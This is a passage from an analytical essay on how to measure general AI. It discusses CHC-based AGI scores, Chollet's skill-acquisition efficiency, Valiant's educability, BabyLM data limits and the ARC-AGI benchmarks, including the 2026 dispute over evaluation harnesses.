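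Equal weighting doesn't avoid this choice, because each ability's weight depends on how many abilities the list contains. Older versions of CHC theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. If we average GPT-5's scores for the two and give the resulting nine abilities equal weight, its total rises from 57% to 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with using a theory that wasn't developed to judge AI, but adds that the weights, the adaptation of the tests and the rule for combining scores are still discretionary.

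### Capability contortions

A system can also use one ability to cover for a weakness in another during a test, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Their main example is using a long context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) in place of long-term memory. If the software gives the model a transcript of everything the user has said, the model can seem to remember it. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and stops working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated material. They make a similar objection to web search, which can reduce invented facts without making the model's own recall more reliable.

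But people use substitutes too. A solicitor looks up cases, and most people keep a calendar. Hernández-Orallo thinks tests of people should allow the tools they normally work with, because testing people without them is unrealistic. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for testing a whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and a test of the model alone may not show how the product performs. They also take no position on how a system should store its memories, as long as it can keep track of information over time.

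They admit that this makes the result depend on the harness. Astra, for example, got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the AGI Society reports that the higher one came with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. That score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because they don't lose their train of thought after every move. Web search is harder to defend in a test of historical knowledge, because the test then measures skill at searching. Burnell and colleagues suggest at least giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

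The memory module is a harder case. *Agent Zero Memory* tried eight different language models with the same module, and all scored between 92.2% and 95.6% on LongMemEval. The result is better evidence about the module than about any of the models. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some modules, and suggest one that would continually adjust the model's weights as it gained experience, but they say that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for integrated memory. Yet their sample questions include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, which a database can do easily. A grader who followed the sample questions might give points that the paper's discussion seems to rule out.

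It seems best for a test of versatility to allow substitutes for memory, such as notes, but to check whether they work across many tasks and over a long period. Notes may be enough for a waiter's regular orders but not for an interpreter's vocabulary. A tester who included both kinds of work would not have to decide in advance what counts as real memory.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

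A test has measurement invariance across two groups if the same score indicates the same level of ability in both. If a reading test used stories about cricket, an Indian child might score higher than an equally good reader from Norway. Hernández-Orallo argues that human tests lack this property between people and machines, and that some lack it even between adults and children. He reports that researchers have built programs that excel at number series and other intelligence-test problems but can do nothing else. In a person, the same scores would be fairly good evidence of a more general ability to reason.

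*Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis's chapter in the same OECD volume, explains why this happens. Designers of human tests want to distinguish between people, so they take for granted what nearly everyone shares. Hardly any exam tests basic common sense, and none gives marks for writing "I don't know". Davis's example is a program that could answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but might not be able to say whether a watermelon can be folded.

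Davis adds that trivial changes to a question, such as an extra space, could make a program fail, and that a program with a good score might still make rare but disastrous mistakes. His examples are from the time of GPT-3 and do not show what current models get wrong, but the argument about test design does not depend on them because it concerns what human tests leave out.

CHC theory has the same problem. Factor analysis finds abilities by studying differences between people, so it can easily miss one that everybody has to about the same degree. It can also treat separate abilities as one because they happen to go together in people. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for recognising letters and words, a part of the test that includes finding the missing letter in "do_r". Few people who can write a clear essay would find that difficult, but GPT-4 did because it took in text in chunks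 that were often longer than a letter.

Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold tried to avoid this by listing 14 abilities drawn from research on people, animals and AI, including navigation, communication and the ability to judge one's own chance of success. They treated two abilities as separate if a system, living or artificial, could conceivably have one without the other. This rule suits machines better, but it relies on their judgement about what is conceivable, whereas factor analysis bases its groupings on data.

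Khoja and Hiscott's essay contains some of the clearest evidence against measurement invariance, although they use it to make a different point. Models scored worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. When researchers described the same patterns in words, the best models gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people. The test mainly measures reasoning in people with normal sight, but it seems to have also measured how well those models interpreted images, so a low score did not show whether they reasoned badly.

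Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They test many narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for one strength to hide a weakness. They also advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar but different ones, in case the developer trained the model on the originals. This helps to detect memorised answers and sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't establish that a model that answers correctly has the same further abilities as a person who does. To check that, testers would have to compare models' scores with how well the same models do a wide range of other tasks.

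In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to a related inference. They call it the "ascription fallacy": concluding that a machine works in a human-like way because it performs at a human level. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions by participants in psychology experiments. Its developers presented it as a step toward a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other models information about the structure of one such experiment, without training them on people's choices. In some comparisons, these models predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, so good predictions alone are poor evidence that a model thinks as people do.

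This objection applies more strongly to the AGI score than to the versatility criterion. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are investigating whether machines have the underlying abilities that people have. The criterion requires only that a machine can learn and do the tasks, so a machine that learned bookkeeping in an entirely inhuman way would still count as having learned it. But how the machine does the tasks matters if the tester wants to infer from a few tests how it would do at others, and the main reason for measuring abilities was to avoid thousands of separate tests.

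### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has ten categories, but draws them from several fields of research on the mind and not from CHC theory alone. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
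- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

This list fits the versatility criterion better than the AGI score does, because it includes learning as a distinct faculty. That faculty covers learning from instruction, practice, rewards and watching others, and Burnell and colleagues say a robust system should also retain what it learns. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas the AGI score gives speed the same weight as reasoning.

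Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including the AGI score, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They would give a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system. The tasks would be kept secret, and an independent organisation would check the results. For each of ten faculties, the tester would report the percentage of people the system beat. The tester would not calculate a total, and so would not have to weight the faculties, but would still have to combine the tasks within each one.

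Their interpretation of the results is less convincing. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, and that one above the median on all ten can match at least half of the people in the sample. But few people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. They are related in people, so the true share must be higher, but it would reach half only if the same people were in the top half on every faculty. A system could therefore be as versatile as a typical adult and still fall below the median on several faculties. It would be fairer to compare the system's scores on all ten faculties with those of individual people.

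The framework is also still a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition lack good tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* came with a public competition to create some of these tests. Burnell and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out how well each faculty predicts performance at real work. Anyone building a test of learning would also have to decide how much help the machine may have.

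## How much teaching a machine may be given

The versatility criterion allows a machine about as much teaching as a person ordinarily gets. To apply that limit, a tester has to choose what to measure, such as examples or time. The choice can change the result, because a machine may need ten times as many examples as a person but only a tenth of the time.

Suppose Maya, who has just left school, and a language model both learn to process travel insurance claims. They study the same manual, practise on past claims and get corrections from the same supervisor, until each handles 90% of new claims correctly. The figures below are invented, except for the brain's power use of about 20 watts, which is real, and the last row, which is roughly realistic.

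| What the tester holds equal | Maya used | The machine used | Does the machine pass within Maya's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice claims | 40 | 400 | No |
| Corrections from the supervisor | 60 | 15 | Yes |
| Time | 80 hours | 3 hours | Yes |
| Energy while learning | 1.6 kWh | 30 kWh | No |
| Words heard or read beforehand | A few hundred million at most | Trillions | No |

An employer who pays the supervisor would probably care most about corrections, while a researcher who wants to know how well the machine generalises would look at practice claims.

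A tester can also count training energy in total or divide it among copies of the model. Maya's brain used about 3,200 kWh in her first 18 years. If a developer used 32 million kWh to train the model, that is 10,000 times as much. But if the developer then runs a million copies, each copy's share is 32 kWh, a hundredth of Maya's total. It seems best not to divide the energy among copies when the question is how well a system learns, because the copying comes after the learning.

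Corrections also differ in how much information they give. Suppose a wrong payment could have any of 64 equally likely causes. If the supervisor answers only yes or no, even a learner who asks good questions will usually need about six answers to find the cause, because each answer at best halves the possibilities. A supervisor who says "you used last year's exchange rate" identifies the cause in one remark. A fair limit on teaching must therefore specify the kind of instruction as well as the amount.

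### Valiant's educability

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, has built a theory around kinds of instruction. In Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?* (2024), he calls notions like smartness and intelligence "almost like nonsense" because nobody can define them precisely. He prefers educability, by which he means the ability to learn from examples, take in explicitly stated knowledge, and combine what was learned in both ways to deal with a new situation. Nilsson used "educable" for a machine that people could teach thousands of jobs, while Valiant's definition concerns the abilities that such teaching would rely on.

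Valiant gave learning from examples a mathematical definition in 1984. A learner succeeds if it will probably find a rule that is approximately correct. For a learner that has to choose among N possible rules, one of which is right, the following number of examples is enough:

m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Here ε is the share of new cases that the learner may get wrong, δ is the chance that it gets more than that share wrong, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a million possible rules could determine which claims are urgent, and the learner must have a 95% chance of finding one that is wrong on at most 10% of new claims. About 170 examples are enough. If built-in knowledge narrows the plausible rules to 1,000, about 100 are enough. If the supervisor states the rule, the learner may need none. Built-in knowledge and explicit instruction can both replace examples, so a tester who counts only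 examples will misjudge how much help a learner had.

A test of educability would need at least three parts. In the claims office, it might go like this:

1. The learner sees photographs of damaged suitcases labelled "type A" or "type B", with no explanation, and then has to label new ones.
2. The supervisor says that type A claims go to the airline and that airline claims need a blue form. The learner then answers questions about these rules.
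3. The learner sees a new photograph and has to choose the right form.

If a learner labels 90% of photographs correctly and applies the rules correctly 95% of the time, it should choose the right form about 86% of the time. A score of 60% would suggest that it has trouble combining what it learned from examples with what it learned from instruction. The tester should invent the labels and the rules so the learner cannot already know them.

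Valiant adds that any learner needs a policy about which sources to believe, and that the best policy seems to depend on the surroundings. For example, a trusting learner does well among honest teachers but badly among liars. He argues that if no policy is best everywhere, no single scale can rank people or machines by general intelligence. This is a good argument against a universal scale, but it matters less to the versatility criterion, which assumes ordinary teachers, who are mostly honest and sometimes mistaken. A tester could include a few mistakes in the lessons and see whether the learner notices.

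### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Educability does not provide a way to add up the different kinds of help a system has had. François Chollet attempts this in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In words, a system's score on each task is the difficulty of generalising from its training, divided by the total of what it knew beforehand and what it received during training. The overall score is the average over a chosen scope of tasks:

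Intelligence = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

The terms mean:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only successful curricula, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.
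- GD is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the shortest program that solves the task which remains unexplained, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
- P stands for priors, the share of that solution that the starting state already supplies.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, again as a share of the solution's length.

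Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and systems A and B both reach the required skill. For simplicity, let ω and θ be 1 and let each system have only one possible curriculum. Both systems start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, so their priors are 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. A learns the task from 800 bits of relevant information, so its experience is 0.8. B absorbs information slowly and has to see many of the examples again. Repeated information counts again if B has not yet absorbed it, so B's experience is 3.8.

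A scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, and B scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. They would tie on a test of skill alone, but A is four times as intelligent as B by Chollet's definition.

The engineers of a third system, C, knew the task and built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. C needs only 100 bits of training, so its priors and experience also add up to 1. But its starting state leaves only a tenth of the solution unexplained, so its generalisation difficulty, and therefore its score, can be at most 0.1. C scores the lowest of the three even though it needs the least training.

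Nobody can do this calculation for a real system. Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience all depend on the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method can find that program. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem. Testers could use the shortest program they found, but its length is only an upper limit on the true length. Priors depend on the difference between two such lengths, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. To calculate the probabilities, testers would need to list every way someone might teach the system. The value of each task is a matter of judgement. Skill is the only part that testers can estimate just by running the system.

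Chollet does not expect testers to calculate the formula exactly. He accepts that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. For comparisons with people, he would use tasks that assume only a few kinds of knowledge that people seem to have from birth, such as the idea that objects persist and a sense of small numbers. He designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark along these lines.

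The formula is still useful for thinking about pretraining. It adds priors and experience, so calling pretraining one or the other changes the total little. It also counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so having read a million cookery books would barely lower a model's score on a plumbing task.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Baby Scale* (2026) puts the total for early development at 10 million to 100 million words, and notes that modern language models' training sets often contain 1 trillion to 10 trillion.

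Some models are now trained on more text than that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. That is about 24 trillion words by a common rule of thumb for English, three-quarters of a word per token, although much of the corpus is computer code and text in other languages. A child who heard a million words a month would need two million years to hear that many.

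The machine gets hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a child, but about the same amount of data if we count everything that reaches the senses. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in her first four years. If her eyes send her brain roughly two megabytes a second, that comes to about 115 terabytes. DeepSeek's corpus, at four bytes per token, is about 128 terabytes. The byte count probably understates the machine's advantage, because much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without any of it.

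Children's rate of learning also changes with age. Frank fitted a mathematical model to parents' reports of the words used by 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Its main parameter, κ, describes whether experience counts for more as a child gets older. If κ is 1, doubling a child's age doubles the odds that she says a given word. His estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling her age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. He found values of around 1 for GPT-2, an early language model, when he trained it on 24 million words of speech to children.

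A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. This may be partly because older children use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank's evidence comes from statistical fit, not experiments, and GPT-2 is a poor guide to how current models learn. But if he is right about children, there is no single human rate of learning for a machine to match. A machine that already knows a language is better compared with an adult trainee than with a toddler.

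### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train language models on roughly the number of words a child hears. According to its website, an older model, Chinchilla, was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current BabyLM rules. Entrants may train on 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. They may choose their own text or use the organisers' corpus, which is mostly speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles. A model may read a full-sized corpus about ten times. The organisers set this cap partly because hundreds of repetitions would be unlike childhood. They don't limit computation, because it is harder to count than words and because, by some estimates,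 entries are unlikely to use more of it than a child's brain does.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round came close to Llama 70B, a much larger model, on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair. The models still did worse than people on a set of language comprehension tasks. In the Strict-Small track, the best overall score was 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline model trained by the organisers. In the Strict track, the best baseline scored higher than the best new model, 43.5 to 39.0.

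*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the public 2026 Strict-Small leaderboard as it stood on 8 September. The paper's own model, which an autonomous AI research system developed, ranked first with 42.25, an average of nine measures that included different tests from before. The ten leading models compared in the paper chose the grammatical sentence 67% to 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On questions about everyday physical actions they scored between 36% and 41%, against 37.5% for guessing. So from ten million words, these models learned a fair amount of grammar but almost no physical common sense that the test can detect.

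Giving models pictures has not helped much so far, even though children learn while seeing what people are talking about. Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, replaced half of a 100-million-word corpus with picture captions and gave the model a single summary of each picture. Its grammar score fell from 75.2% to 71.4%. In a variant of the model, captions without pictures lowered the score by 5.7 points, and adding the pictures recovered about 1.9 points, though with only three runs that gain is uncertain. The change of text therefore seems to have caused much of the drop. A single summary of a picture is also very different from what a child gets by watching someone talk about milk while pouring it.

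The most important BabyLM finding for versatility is about in-context learning, which is picking up a task from instructions or examples within a session. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the models this way but concluded that models trained on so little text could not do it reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Limiting machines to the number of words a child encounters would currently rule out those that people can teach by telling them what to do.

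### Whether pretraining should count

Chollet argues that with unlimited priors or unlimited training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, so its skill is little evidence of how well it generalises. If a language model was trained on thousands of pages about insurance claims, its success in the claims office may owe more to those pages than to the supervisor's teaching. On this view, pretraining counts as teaching, and a machine that needed trillions of words of pretraining has far exceeded the limit of ordinary teaching.

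The opposing argument is that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped Maya's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and she then had 18 years of upbringing. Nobody counts those years as part of her training course. If pretraining gives a machine what evolution and upbringing gave her, the tester should start counting the machine's teaching when the supervisor's lessons begin.

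The comparison with evolution is weak if we look at how much information each process passes on. Evolution involved an enormous number of trials, but very little information from them reached Maya. Chollet calls evolution an "extremely low-bandwidth" way of storing information about the world in genes, because it can record only what affects survival and stays the same for long enough. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and most of it isn't specific to the brain. A model with a trillion adjustable values, stored at one byte each, takes up more than a thousand times as much space.

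Evolution and training text also differ in content. Evolution could not prepare anyone for insurance claims, whereas the internet contains manuals, sample forms and complaints about them. Turing also drew the analogy differently, comparing evolution to changes in his child machine's design rather than to its lessons. By that analogy, the research that produced a model's design corresponds to evolution, and the text it is trained on corresponds to upbringing.

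The comparison with upbringing is better. Maya's schooling included reading, arithmetic and a good deal of general knowledge, and the training course relies on all of it. The machine's upbringing is still very generous, with about 100,000 times as many words as hers.

How much a machine's pretraining matters depends on the claim. Anyone who says that a machine learns as efficiently as a child has to count pretraining, and on present evidence that claim fails by a wide margin if we measure efficiency in words. The versatility criterion concerns what a machine can learn from ordinary teaching, so a machine could meet it even if its pretraining was very inefficient. Similarly, a person who took 40 years to finish school but then learned every new job in a fortnight would still be a versatile employee.

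It therefore seems reasonable to treat pretraining as part of the machine's starting state, with two conditions. Any further training the developer does for a particular job should count as teaching, because otherwise the developer could move all the lessons into pretraining. And the tester should measure performance before and after the lessons, so that skills the machine already had don't count as learning.

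Chollet's side can still reasonably reply that the more human tasks pretraining covers, the fewer remain on which a tester can observe any learning. Success on the tasks it covers is little evidence of how well the machine would cope with a trade that nobody has written about, so the tester has to find or invent unfamiliar tasks.

### Learning that ends with the session

A machine that learns a new task from ordinary teaching may still forget it when the session ends, as GPT-5 did. Suppose the supervisor needs two hours to explain how to handle a new kind of claim. Maya needs the explanation once, with perhaps an hour of reminders during the year. A machine that forgets overnight would need it on each of 250 working days, or 500 hours in all. It would pass a one-day test within Maya's limit, but over a year it would take more than 160 times as much of the supervisor's time as she does.

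The office could save a transcript of the lesson and give it to the machine every morning. This would take no more of the supervisor's time, so the machine would pass if the tester counted her hours. But it would fail if the tester counted words as BabyLM does, including repeated readings, because it would read the same lesson 250 times. Counting the supervisor's hours seems fairer here, since people also reread their notes.

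Chollet's formula does not measure this kind of forgetting. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes a system returns to its starting state before each new task. A machine that forgot everything between tasks would therefore get the same score as one that remembered everything and could use it later. He says the definition could be extended to learning over a lifetime, and a test of versatility would need that extension.

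### Wang and Thórisson on limited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang builds the limit into his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has a fixed processing capacity, and tasks can arrive at any time, must be answered before a deadline, and may concern things that nobody planned for. A program that applies the same procedure every time shows no intelligence in this sense, however good its answers are.

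Kristinn Thórisson and his group at Reykjavik University similarly treat shortages of time, energy and knowledge as part of what a learner must handle. They have also argued that AI needs a theory of tasks, which would let a tester change one property of a task, such as its time pressure, and see how the learner responds.

In the claims office, the tester might give Maya and the machine one day to prepare for a job that normally takes two weeks to learn. Claims would arrive faster than anyone could process them, and at noon the airline would change its rules. The tester would record which claims each handled first and how soon each recovered from the change. This largely avoids the dispute about pretraining, because a system may know any amount beforehand as long as it doesn't know enough for the task.

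A high score on adaptation alone would not satisfy the versatility criterion, because a system could adapt sensibly and still process most claims wrongly. It is also hard to make two very different learners equally short of resources. A model that reads the whole manual in a minute would have plenty of time on a day when Maya had almost none. The tester could send it more claims until it was equally short of time, but then it would be doing a different job. It seems better to give both the same job and deadline, because the versatility criterion does not require a machine to find learning as hard as people do.

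## Measuring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the most developed attempt to invent unfamiliar tasks and measure how efficiently a system learns them. Chollet introduced the first alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two more. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is close to the versatility criterion, but it compares the machine's efficiency with a person's instead of limiting the amount of teaching.

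### A grid puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle, easier than most, in which B is a blue cell, R is a red cell and a dot is an empty one:

```
Example 1:   B B B      B B B
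             B . B  ->  B R B
             B B B      B B B

Example 2:   B B B      B B B
             B . .  ->  B . .
             B B B      B B B

New grid:    B B B . B B B B
             B . . . B . . B
             B B B . B B B B
```

The middle cell turns red in Example 1 but stays empty in Example 2, where the only difference is a gap in the blue outline. This suggests that red fills any space that blue completely encloses, rather than always filling the middle cell. In the new grid, only the right-hand shape has no gap, so the solver should colour the two cells inside it red.

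ARC-AGI puzzles have different rules, so remembering old solutions doesn't help much. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 and has puzzles that often require several steps of reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and responds with one of a few keys or a click. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both. In the public game tu93, for example, the player has to get through a maze, and later levels add guards and then patrols. A first-time player might go about it roughly like this:

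1. She presses each key once to see which block moves. That tells her which piece she controls.
2. She tries to cross a coloured line and can't, so she decides that the lines are walls.
3. She notices an unusual block on the far side, guesses that it is the goal and steers toward it. The level ends, so the guess was right.
4. On a later level she runs into a guard, loses her progress and learns to avoid guards.
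5. When the guards start to patrol, she waits a few turns to see their route before she moves. Each turn of waiting counts as an action.

The game has nine levels, and nine of the 13 people who tried it finished them all.

### Core knowledge and hidden games

The designers limit the games to "core knowledge", the few ideas that people seem to have from very early in life. These include the ideas that objects persist, that one space can be inside or outside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. They exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". In terms of Chollet's formula, the designers are trying to keep priors equal so that the score mainly reflects experience.

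They can do this only roughly. One public game, ls20, gives the player three lives, which anyone who has played video games will recognise. A language model has also been trained on a lot of text about video games, but it usually gets each screen as text, so it has to identify shapes from rows of symbols, whereas a person would see them at a glance.

The designers also check that the games differ from one another. They reject a new game if a single program could solve both it and an existing game in less than half the length of two separate programs. This is a rare attempt at an exact definition of "unrelated tasks", although the designers apply it only within one kind of game.

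Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models through their developers' online services, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of learning. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves.

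Hidden games prevent a developer from training on the test, but not from training on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI uses, so its training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material.

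### Counting actions

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a machine needs with the number a person needs. For each level that the machine completes, the formula is:

Level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the machine took, and h is the median number taken by the people who completed the level on their first attempt. If h is 10 and a is 20, the machine scores 25%. A cap limits how much an unusually short solution can raise the average.

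Later levels count for more because they depend on what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A machine that matches people on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions as they do on the fifth scores 75% (10/15 + 5/15 × 0.25). If it never completes the fifth, it scores 67%.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, or write a program to simulate the game, without lowering its score. ARC Prize chose to count actions because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines. "Efficient" here therefore describes how much a system has to see and try, not how much computation it uses.

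### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated that humans score 100% and the most advanced AI models score 0.26%. To get the human figure, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games in a San Francisco test centre. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

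So the 100% means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

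The earlier benchmarks have the same problem. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports human scores of 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, but only two people were tested. In *H-ARC* (2025), LeGris, Vong and colleagues later collected attempts at the public puzzles from more than 1,700 people. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the foundation's website gives an average human score of 60%, but it is unclear which puzzles that covers.

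The forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. The complaint is fair about the human figure, because a panel's combined ability is a poor baseline for a criterion about one person, just as all the village's trades together were a poor baseline for Ana.

The complaint is weaker when applied to the models' score. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as humans on a level, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would score 4%. A score below 1% therefore means that the models failed to finish most levels, regardless of how the finished levels are scored.

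### The scores in 2026

AI systems scored poorly on the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, for about five years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

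ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to full marks in eight months. At its launch in March, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, one for each of two harnesses:

- **The standard harness** lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
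- **The provider adapter** also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores that the foundation released on 4 December for newer models.

| Model | Month of release | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | Before March | 0.5% | No score |
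| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*The results page doesn't name the harness for this score, but it is presumably the adapter, since the standard score is lower.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the scores come from different tests. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. The harness also affects which model scores best. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness but is slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter, where the scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models well.

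### Whether kept memory is outside help

The dispute over the harness began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

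OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other replaces dropped material with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the interface that has these settings, so it had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a gap in the same direction.

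It is less clear how much of the gap comes from preserved reasoning. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from the summaries or from thinking in its visible replies.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI that it used a plain harness because leaving out provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives another reason, that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence and not that of the engineers who prepared it. The paper supports this with a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A good score with such a harness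 may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar games.

The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses built around particular games, but a much weaker one against memory, which is useful for almost any task. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so comparing models with them seems fairer with the adapter. The paper accepts that good general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models, and its rules already allowed models to use tools hidden behind their developers' interfaces.

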